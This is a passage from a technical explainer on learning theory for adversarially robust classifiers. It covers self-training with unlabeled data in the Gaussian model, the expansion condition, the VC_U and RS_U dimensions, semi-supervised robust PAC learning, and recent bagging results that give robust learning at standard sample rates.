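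This problem isn't visible in the overall error rate, which is 25%, so γ is ½. If the same share of wrong labels were spread randomly over all inputs, the average would be (3.75, 1.25), which is shorter but points in the right direction. The 1/γ² factor depends on mistakes being random in this way. In the subgroup itself, γ is close to −1, so every additional input supports the wrong answer. Robust training doesn't help, because it makes the wrong predictions more stable.

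A base classifier can go wrong like this when its labeled examples include no members of the subgroup. Its second weight is then pure noise, and its labels for the subgroup are nearly random. Each round of averaging multiplies a small tilt by about 2.6, so the subgroup's labels end up almost all right or almost all wrong, depending on the sign of that noise. Including one subgroup member among ten labeled examples makes the tilt positive 99.9% of the time, which helps more than any amount of unlabeled data would.

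### Signals in only a few coordinates

The harm an attack does to a linear classifier is proportional to ‖θ‖₁/‖θ‖. Carmon and colleagues point out that if μ is dense, meaning its signal is spread across a large share of the coordinates, good linear classifiers are typically dense too, so attacks harm them all by a similar amount.

If μ is sparse, two classifiers with the same signal ratio can differ greatly in robustness. Suppose only 100 of the million coordinates of μ in the worked example are nonzero, each with a value of 100, so ‖μ‖ is unchanged. An attack then lowers the signal ratio of μ itself by only 0.04, instead of up to 4.45. But the averaging classifier doesn't benefit, because noise makes its other 999,900 weights nonzero. With ten labels, its ‖θ‖₁ is still about 0.8√d‖θ‖ and its robust error is still 99.5%.

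The learner can remove most of that noise by setting small weights to zero. With ten labels, the noise in each weight has a standard deviation of 18. A cutoff of 75 keeps about 92 of the 100 useful weights and about 25 useless ones. The signal ratio rises from 1 to almost 16, and an attack lowers it by only 0.05. Ten labels are then enough for robustness without any unlabeled data. This doesn't contradict the lower bound of Schmidt and colleagues, which averages over mean vectors that are almost always dense.

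If the signal is spread over 10,000 coordinates with a value of 10 each, a learner can't reliably identify those coordinates from ten labels, but unlabeled data can help. Deng and colleagues prove that it helps even if the unlabeled clusters are far from the labeled ones, as long as the same k coordinates separate the clusters in both datasets and the differences are large enough to detect. The learner finds those coordinates with a version of expectation–maximization, then trains on only those coordinates of the labeled data. The number of labels needed for robustness then grows as √k·log d instead of √d.

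### Weaker conditions

Other results assume less about the shape of the data. *Theoretical Analysis of Self-Training with Deep Networks on Unlabeled Data* (Wei, Shen and colleagues, 2020) replaces the Gaussian clusters with a condition on how the inputs of a class are connected. *Robustness to Adversarial Perturbations in Learning from Incomplete Data* (Najafi, Maeda and colleagues, 2019) studies soft labels and an adversary who changes the whole distribution. The table shows which kind of error each result bounds.

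| Result | Main conditions | Error bounded |
|---|---|---|
| Carmon and colleagues, irrelevant data | Gaussian clusters, large enough relevant fraction | Robust |
| Deng and colleagues | Small shift relative to the distance between clusters | Robust |
| Saberi and colleagues | Round Gaussian clusters, small shift | Robust and standard |
| Saberi and colleagues | Gaussian clusters of other shapes, small shift | Standard |
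| Frei and colleagues | Round clusters, accurate base classifier | Standard |
| Wei and colleagues | Expansion, separation, error below one third in each class | Standard |
| Najafi and colleagues | Large enough share of labeled data | Robust, for a distributional adversary |

Frei and colleagues stay closest to the Gaussian model. The noise must have the same distribution in every direction, with a density that falls with distance from the center, tails no heavier than exponential and enough probability near the center. The Gaussian and other round log-concave distributions qualify, but the example with variances of 1 and 9 doesn't. The theorem covers only standard error, but its proof bounds the angle between the classifier and μ, which also bounds the excess robust error if the adversary can move an input only a limited Euclidean distance. The angle doesn't give this bound when the limit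 is on each coordinate, because the most accurate and most robust directions can then differ.

Wei and colleagues assume a condition called expansion. Two inputs are neighbors if allowed perturbations of each can produce the same input. A class expands by a factor c if, for every sufficiently small set of its inputs, the set together with all its neighbors is at least c times as probable as the set alone. They require c to be above 3 for sets up to the size of the base classifier's error in its worst class, which must be below one third. They also require separation, meaning that only a small share κ of inputs can change their true class under an allowed perturbation.

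The learner minimizes a weighted sum of the disagreement with the pseudo-labels and the stability loss. Consider a group of mislabeled inputs. By expansion, the group has at least c − 1 times as many neighbors outside it, and many of those have correct pseudo-labels. A stable classifier gives neighbors the same label, so copying the group's mistakes would force it to contradict a larger number of correct pseudo-labels. Correcting the mistakes is cheaper. The theorem states that the best classifier by this measure satisfies

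standard error ≤ 2/(c − 1) · (standard error of the base classifier) + 2cκ/(c − 1).

The bound is 6.4% when c = 6, κ = 0 and the base classifier misclassifies 16% of each class.

The theorem covers only standard error, but a bound on robust error follows from it. If B is the theorem's right-hand side, rearranging the learner's objective, which includes the stability loss, shows that this loss is at most B − (1/c) × (the base classifier's error). Robust error is at most standard error plus stability loss, so in the example it is at most 6.4% + 3.7%, or about 10%.

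Expansion rules out the subgroup failure because a subgroup far from the rest of its class has no neighbors outside itself, so its expansion factor is close to 1. But expansion is hard to satisfy when the adversary can change each coordinate only slightly. In the worked example, 16% of a cluster has a first coordinate more than one standard deviation above the mean. Neighbors can differ by at most 2ε = 0.5 in that coordinate, less than 1% of a standard deviation, so adding this set's neighbors makes it only 1.4% more probable. Wei and colleagues mention a weaker version that considers only subsets of the mislabeled inputs. They also allow neighbors to include altered copies of an image, such as the crops and color changes used in data augmentation, which makes expansion easier to satisfy.

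Checking the expansion condition on real images is difficult because it concerns the whole distribution, and the images in a training set are too far apart to be neighbors, so Wei and colleagues used an image generator. For typical misclassified images, they searched the generator's possible outputs and found correctly classified images much closer than any in a training set of 100,000. This result makes expansion plausible for images but doesn't measure c.

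Najafi and colleagues worked on the problem in 2019, at the same time as the other three groups. Their method gives each input a soft label instead of a single pseudo-label, weighting every possible label according to the adversarial loss it would produce. Their adversary can move some inputs far and leave others alone, as long as the average distance stays within a limit. An adversary that must keep every input within that limit is a special case, so a bound on the loss under their adversary also holds for this weaker one if both measure distance in the same way.

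Their guarantee holds if the labeled share of the data is at least the minimum supervision ratio, which depends on the distribution and the family of classifiers. If this ratio is above zero, the number of labels has to grow in proportion to the unlabeled data, whereas a fixed number of labels is enough in the Gaussian model.

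## Guarantees that hold for every data distribution

The proofs for the Gaussian model and similar models all make assumptions about the data distribution. Carmon and colleagues end their paper by asking whether enough unlabeled data is "a universal cure" for the gaps between standard and robust learning. Answering this requires a theory that restricts the family of classifiers but assumes nothing about how the inputs are distributed.

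### PAC learning and perturbation sets

The usual theory of this kind is PAC ("probably approximately correct") learning. A learner is given a class H of classifiers, such as all linear ones, and examples drawn independently from an unknown distribution. With probability at least 1 − δ, it must output a classifier whose error is at most ε above that of the best classifier in H. Here ε is the excess error, not the perturbation radius. The number of examples may depend on H, ε and δ but not on the distribution, so it must be enough for the worst distribution.

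A class shatters a set of points if its members can label those points in every possible way. The VC dimension of the class, written VC below, is the size of the largest set it shatters. For the linear classifiers of the Gaussian model, it equals the number of coordinates, d. If some classifier in H makes no errors, standard learning needs on the order of

(VC + log(1/δ)) / ε

examples. If none does, ε² replaces ε.

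In robust learning, each input x has a perturbation set U(x), which contains every input the adversary can substitute for x. U(x) can be all points within some radius of x, but the theory allows any set. A distribution is robustly realizable if some classifier in H has zero robust error on it.

### VC_U and RS_U

In *VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly*, Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2019) proved that every class with finite VC dimension is robustly learnable, whatever the perturbation sets. To find out how many examples this takes, they defined two more dimensions, now called VC_U and RS_U.

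VC_U is defined on whole perturbation sets instead of single points. It is the largest k for which there are inputs x₁, …, x_k such that, for every choice of labels y₁, …, y_k, some classifier in H gives the label yᵢ to every point in U(xᵢ), for all i at once.

The robust shattering dimension, RS_U, has a weaker requirement. Each xᵢ comes with two other inputs, zᵢ⁺ and zᵢ⁻, whose perturbation sets both contain xᵢ. For every choice of labels, some classifier in H must label all of U(zᵢ⁺) positive wherever yᵢ is positive, and all of U(zᵢ⁻) negative wherever yᵢ is negative. The inequalities VC_U ≤ RS_U ≤ VC always hold.

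A small example, simplified from a construction by Montasser and colleagues, shows how much the two can differ. The inputs are three positions on a line, and the adversary can move an input by one step. The class has two classifiers, which differ only at the middle position.

| | Left | Middle | Right | Robust at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier A | + | + | − | Left |
| Classifier B | + | − | − | Right |

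VC_U is 0 because no input has a perturbation set that can be labeled entirely positive and can also be labeled entirely negative. The set around the left position can be all positive but never all negative, the reverse is true for the right position, and the set around the middle always contains both labels. But RS_U is 1, with the middle as x, the left as z⁺ and the right as z⁻. If there are n separate lines, with A or B chosen independently on each, VC_U is still 0, while RS_U and VC are both n.

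Suppose that only one end of each line ever occurs, and the learner doesn't know which. A robust classifier must give the middle the same label as that end. If the learner has seen no example from a line, it can only guess that label. With 1,000 equally likely lines, the learner needs about 2,300 examples to bring its expected robust error down to 5%. Every classifier in the class labels the left end positive and the right end negative, so the learner would do just as well if those examples were unlabeled.

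Montasser and colleagues proved that supervised robust learning always needs at least on the order of RS_U/ε examples. The example suggests that many of them can be unlabeled.

### An algorithm with few labels

Attias, Hanneke and Mansour proved this in general in *A Characterization of Semi-Supervised Adversarially-Robust PAC Learnability*. They begin with a learner that is given the set of inputs that can occur. If the distribution is robustly realizable, the learner can discard every classifier whose prediction changes within the perturbation set of some input in this set, without discarding the perfectly robust classifier. Each remaining classifier's robust error equals its standard error, so standard learning is enough. On the inputs that can occur, the remaining classifiers have a VC dimension of at most VC_U, so the learner needs only on the order of VC_U/ε labels.

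A learner with a finite unlabeled sample can't discard classifiers this way, because it doesn't know all the inputs that can occur. The algorithm of Attias and colleagues instead works in four steps:

1. Replace each classifier in H by a partial one, which is undefined at x if the original's prediction changes anywhere in U(x). An undefined prediction counts as a mistake.
2. Use the labeled examples to learn a classifier h₁ with a standard error of at most ε/3.
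3. Label the unlabeled inputs with h₁.
4. Run a supervised robust learner on the result, and output its classifier h₂.

The last three steps are robust self-training, with h₁ as the base classifier. The label savings come from the first step. A set of partial classifiers shatters some points only if it produces every labeling of them and leaves none undefined, so the set used in this step has VC dimension exactly VC_U. Learning from partial classifiers requires a special method, which Alon and coauthors developed in 2021. Their method needs on the order of VC_U/ε labels, up to logarithmic factors.

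The robust error of h₂ is at most ε because it is bounded by the sum of three errors, each at most ε/3. The perfectly robust classifier in H disagrees with the pseudo-labels only where h₁ is wrong, so its robust error against them is at most ε/3. The robust learner comes within ε/3 of the lowest robust error in H on the pseudo-labels, so h₂ has a robust error of at most 2ε/3 against them. Measuring against the true labels instead adds at most the error of h₁, which is at most ε/3.

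The larger complexity of robust learning matters only in step 4, where all the labels come from h₁. The unlabeled sample has to be as large as the labeled sample that a supervised robust learner would need, but enlarging it requires no additional labels.

The argument works however h₁ is obtained. If a method reaches standard error ε/3 on a particular distribution, enough unlabeled inputs turn its classifier into one with robust error at most ε, provided the distribution is robustly realizable by a class with finite VC dimension. In that case, the answer to Carmon and colleagues' question is yes.

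Linear classifiers show how large the saving in labels can be. Suppose the inputs lie in a ball of radius 1 in d dimensions, and the adversary can move them by a Euclidean distance of up to r. Attias and colleagues note that VC_U is then about 1/r², regardless of d. But RS_U is at least d − 1. To prove this bound, one can place d − 1 independent points on a level surface through the center, with each zᵢ⁺ a distance r above its point and each zᵢ⁻ a distance r below. For every choice of labels, tilting the level boundary slightly puts each point on the required side and still leaves a distance of r to the z's that match the labels. With r = 0.1 and a million dimensions, the number of labels scales with about 100 and the total number of inputs with about a million. This construction needs an adversary who can just reach the level boundary. If the adversary's radius were any smaller, the level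 boundary would itself be robust and the learner wouldn't need to find the tilt.

### Why standard learning has no such gap

If the adversary can't change anything, U(x) contains only x, and VC_U, RS_U and VC are all equal. Unlabeled data then can't reduce the worst-case number of labels by more than a constant factor. The hardest distributions for standard learning put most of their probability on a shattered set of points, where any labeling is possible. Even a learner that knows these points still has to see most of their labels.

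In the example with the lines, the learner knows the label of every input that occurs but not which inputs occur, so it doesn't know where its predictions have to be stable. Unlabeled data can supply that information.

### When no classifier is perfectly robust

If the best classifier in H has a robust error of η instead of zero, the same algorithm's guarantee weakens to a robust error of at most 3η + ε, with on the order of VC_U/ε² labels. The standard error of h₁ can be as high as η + ε/3. The best classifier's own errors add to those of the pseudo-labels, so its robust error against them can reach 2η + ε/3. The robust learner adds up to ε/3, and measuring error against the true labels instead of the pseudo-labels adds up to another η + ε/3.

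With η = 10% and ε = 3%, the bound guarantees a robust error of at most 33%. With two equally common classes, it becomes useless once η reaches one sixth, because a classifier that always predicts the same class has a robust error of 50%. For comparison, the most robust CIFAR-10 network on RobustBench has a robust error of 26%.

To guarantee η + ε, a learner needs on the order of RS_U labels, even if it knows the distribution of the inputs exactly. If both ends of a line occur, the label of the middle can match only one of them, so the classifier can be robust at only one end. When labels are noisy, the better choice depends on how often each end has each label. The learner can't find this out from unlabeled inputs, so it needs labels from every line. Attias and colleagues leave open what error is achievable with only about VC_U labels.

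### When the learner must leave the class

A proper learner always outputs a member of H. In standard learning this restriction does little harm, because any member that fits all the examples is nearly as good as the output of the best possible learner. The robust counterpart of fitting the examples is to choose a member that fits every perturbation of every example, an idealized form of adversarial training. Montasser and colleagues constructed a class with a VC dimension of 1 on which every proper learner fails, including this one.

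The construction has 3m inputs, all positive, whose perturbation sets don't overlap. Each classifier labels everything positive except m "holes", which are single points in the perturbation sets of m different inputs. There is a classifier for every choice of m inputs, and no two classifiers share a hole, which keeps the VC dimension at 1. The data come from only 2m of the inputs, chosen so that one classifier has no holes in their perturbation sets.

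After m examples, the learner can't tell which unseen inputs will never occur. Whatever classifier it chooses from H, on average at least half of the m holes are near inputs that do occur, so the expected robust error is at least ¼. A classifier that labels everything positive would make no errors, but it isn't in H. Montasser and colleagues then combined such constructions for all values of m into a single class that no proper learner can robustly learn from any finite number of examples.

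Attias and colleagues prove that proper learners still fail even with unlabeled data. All the labels here are positive, so an unlabeled input is as informative as a labeled one. Only a learner that knows exactly which inputs can occur can succeed with a predictor from the class.

### Learning with more knowledge of the inputs

Ashtiani, Pathak and Urner (2020), in *Black-box Certification and Learning under Adversarial Perturbations*, had already studied how such knowledge helps a proper learner. They define a classifier's margin area as the set of inputs where an allowed perturbation changes its prediction. The classifier's stability loss is the probability of this area. They assume the learner can look up the exact stability loss of every classifier in H.

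If the distribution is robustly realizable, the learner can find all the classifiers in H that fit the labeled examples, discard those with a stability loss above zero, and output any of the rest. This takes on the order of VC/ε labels, up to logarithmic factors. The known-support method of Attias and colleagues improves on this by discarding unstable classifiers before using the labels, which replaces VC with VC_U.

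A finite unlabeled sample can replace the exact stability losses if the collection of margin areas of classifiers in H has a finite VC dimension V. The learner then outputs any classifier in H that fits the labels and is stable on every unlabeled input. It needs on the order of V/ε unlabeled inputs. This gives the finite-sample guarantee for the stability loss that Zhai and colleagues' theorem lacks, but only when a perfectly robust classifier exists. Ashtiani and colleagues note that V is finite for linear classifiers with the usual kinds of perturbation. V is infinite in the construction with holes, so no finite sample is enough there.

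Without a perfectly robust classifier, even knowing the standard error and stability loss exactly may not be enough to choose the more robust of two classifiers. Ashtiani and colleagues give an example with seven inputs, two classifiers and two possible distributions. Both classifiers have a standard error of one third and a stability loss of one third under either distribution. Under the first distribution, the first classifier's errors and unstable inputs coincide, so its robust error is also one third. The second classifier's errors and unstable inputs overlap only partly, and its robust error is one half. Under the second distribution, the robust errors are reversed. Choosing the better classifier requires knowing how much the errors and unstable inputs overlap, which depends on the labels. The sum of standard error and stability loss counts this overlap twice, so it is only an upper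 bound on robust error.

### Robust learning at the standard rate

For seven years, the best general upper bound for supervised robust learning was the 2019 bound, on the order of VC·VC*/ε examples up to logarithmic factors. VC*, the dual VC dimension, is the VC dimension after classifiers and inputs switch roles. It can be as large as 2^(VC+1) − 1, or 2,047 for a class with a VC dimension of 10. Robust learning might therefore have needed exponentially more examples than ordinary learning in the worst case.

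Two papers in 2026 ruled this out. Montasser (2026), in *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity*, proved that on the order of (VC + log(1/δ))/ε examples are enough for every robustly realizable distribution and every choice of perturbation sets. Hanneke and Shaeiri (2026), in *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates*, independently proved the same result a few weeks later. They also showed that with a best robust error of η, m examples give

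robust error ≤ η + C·( √(η(VC + log(1/δ))/m) + (VC + log(1/δ))/m ),

where C is a universal constant. For an excess error of ε, this requires at most on the order of (VC + log(1/δ))/ε² examples. These rates match the lower bounds for standard learning. In the worst case over distributions and perturbation sets, robust learning therefore needs no more examples than standard learning, up to constant factors.

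Both papers use bagging, an old method that trains many classifiers on random parts of the data and takes a majority vote. Each classifier is a member of H that robustly fits its part of the data. Any one classifier may fail at some perturbation of many new inputs, up to half of all inputs in the construction with holes. But different classifiers usually fail at different perturbations, and the adversary has to find a single perturbation at which at least half of the classifiers fail. In the construction with holes, no two classifiers share a hole, so a majority vote among any three different ones is positive everywhere, which makes it the perfect classifier that no proper learner could output.

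Hanneke and Shaeiri give a short proof for the realizable case. They train one classifier on each of the 2^m subsets of m examples. For each example, they take the vote of the classifiers trained without it, and q is the number of examples on which that vote fails at some perturbation zᵢ.

- For each of these q examples, at least half of the classifiers trained without it are wrong at zᵢ, which is at least a quarter of all the classifiers. It follows that at least one sixteenth of the classifiers are wrong at q/5 or more of these points.
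- A class with a given VC dimension can produce at most about (eq/VC)^VC different patterns of right and wrong answers on q points. Some pattern with at least q/5 errors must therefore come from at least 1/(16·(eq/VC)^VC) of all the subsets.
- A classifier is never wrong at a perturbation of an example it was trained on. Every subset that produces this pattern must therefore omit the same q/5 or more examples, and at most a share of 2^(−q/5) of the subsets do.

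The upper limit shrinks exponentially with q and the lower limit only polynomially, so both can hold only if q is at most 60·VC. The chance that the vote fails on a new example is then at most 60·VC/m on average. An additional vote over classifiers trained on different amounts of the data gives a guarantee that holds with high probability.

Training on all 2^m subsets is impossible in practice, but Montasser shows that a random selection is enough, with on the order of VC* + log(1/δ) robust training runs. He also proves that some classes require at least VC* runs if the learner can access the class only through a robust training procedure. With fewer runs, the robust error can exceed 20% with probability at least one third, no matter how many examples the learner has. In standard learning, a vote among three classifiers is enough. Robust learning can therefore require exponentially more computation,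 though not exponentially more data. For linear classifiers, VC* is only about as large as VC. Hanneke and Shaeiri suggest combining adversarially trained networks in a similar way to improve robustness on new images, but they ran no experiments.

### The Gaussian gap is still there

These results are consistent with the Gaussian model, where robust accuracy takes on the order of √d examples and standard accuracy takes a number that doesn't grow with d. For linear classifiers, a learner that has to succeed on every distribution needs on the order of d/ε examples, with or without an adversary. Both kinds of learning need far fewer in the Gaussian model, so an adversary can raise the number needed there without raising the worst-case rate. The table shows the difference for the worked example with a million coordinates, ignoring constants in the second row.

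| Examples for 0.1% error | Standard | Robust |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian model, averaging classifier | 100 | 510 |
| Worst distribution for linear classifiers | 10⁹ | 10⁹ |

Standard and robust learning can need the same number of examples in the worst case but very different numbers on a particular distribution. In the example with n lines, standard learning needs no examples, while robust learning needs on the order of n, which is the VC dimension. Relative to the VC dimension, this gap is even larger than the gap in the Gaussian example.

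The theorem of Attias and colleagues requires on the order of d/ε labels for linear classifiers, so it doesn't explain why so few are enough in the Gaussian model. Without a limit on the size of the inputs, these classifiers have VC_U = RS_U = VC = d, because points can be so far apart that perturbations hardly matter. But their argument works with any base classifier, including the averaging classifier of the Gaussian model. In the worked example, a classifier that uses the true μ has a robust error below 10⁻⁴⁰, so the distribution is robustly realizable for practical purposes. A robust error of 0.1% then requires a base classifier with a standard error of 0.033%, which takes about 120 labels, and this number hardly changes as d grows.

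The analysis specific to the Gaussian model needs only ten labels and about 1,100 unlabeled inputs, while the general argument needs on the order of a billion unlabeled inputs. The general argument also needs more labels because each wrong pseudo-label may cause an error in the final classifier, so the base classifier must be more accurate than the target. In the Gaussian model, wrong pseudo-labels mostly cancel out in the average.

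### What remains of the gap between VC_U and RS_U

The 2026 results reduce the benefit of unlabeled data that theory can guarantee. In 2022, even a version of Attias and colleagues' algorithm without partial classifiers needed only about VC labels, while the best supervised bound at the time was exponential in VC. Supervised robust learning now also needs only about VC labels, so the entire remaining reduction in labels comes from replacing VC with VC_U.

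The new bounds also reduce the amount of unlabeled data the algorithm needs. In its last step, the best robust error against the pseudo-labels is at most ε/3. Substituting this value for η in Hanneke and Shaeiri's bound shows that on the order of VC/ε unlabeled inputs are enough, instead of VC·VC*/ε. The table gives the resulting requirements, omitting constants, logarithmic factors and terms in δ.

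| Method and guaranteed robust error | Labels | Unlabeled inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised, ε if a perfectly robust classifier exists | VC/ε | None |
| With unlabeled data, ε if a perfectly robust classifier exists | VC_U/ε | VC/ε |
| Supervised, η + ε | VC/ε² | None |
| With unlabeled data, 3η + ε | VC_U/ε² | VC/ε² |
| With unlabeled data, η + ε | At least RS_U | Any number |

The separation between labeled and unlabeled data still holds. With the n lines, every supervised algorithm still needs on the order of n labels, because RS_U is n. The reduction in labels can be arbitrarily large because n can be any number, but the VC dimension limits it for a given class.

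For a given class and perturbation sets, the total number of examples needed is between the order of RS_U/ε and the order of VC/ε, and these bounds can be far apart. Montasser and colleagues give an extreme case in which H contains every possible classifier and the adversary can turn any input into any other. The VC dimension is infinite if there are infinitely many inputs. But only the two constant classifiers can be robust, so VC_U and RS_U are both 1, and if one of these classifiers is perfect, a single labeled example is enough to identify it. A later paper by the same three researchers defines a more complicated dimension for each combination of class and perturbation sets. Montasser's 2026 result implies that this dimension is at most a constant multiple of VC, as they had conjectured. It is still unknown whether RS_U alone determines the number of examples.
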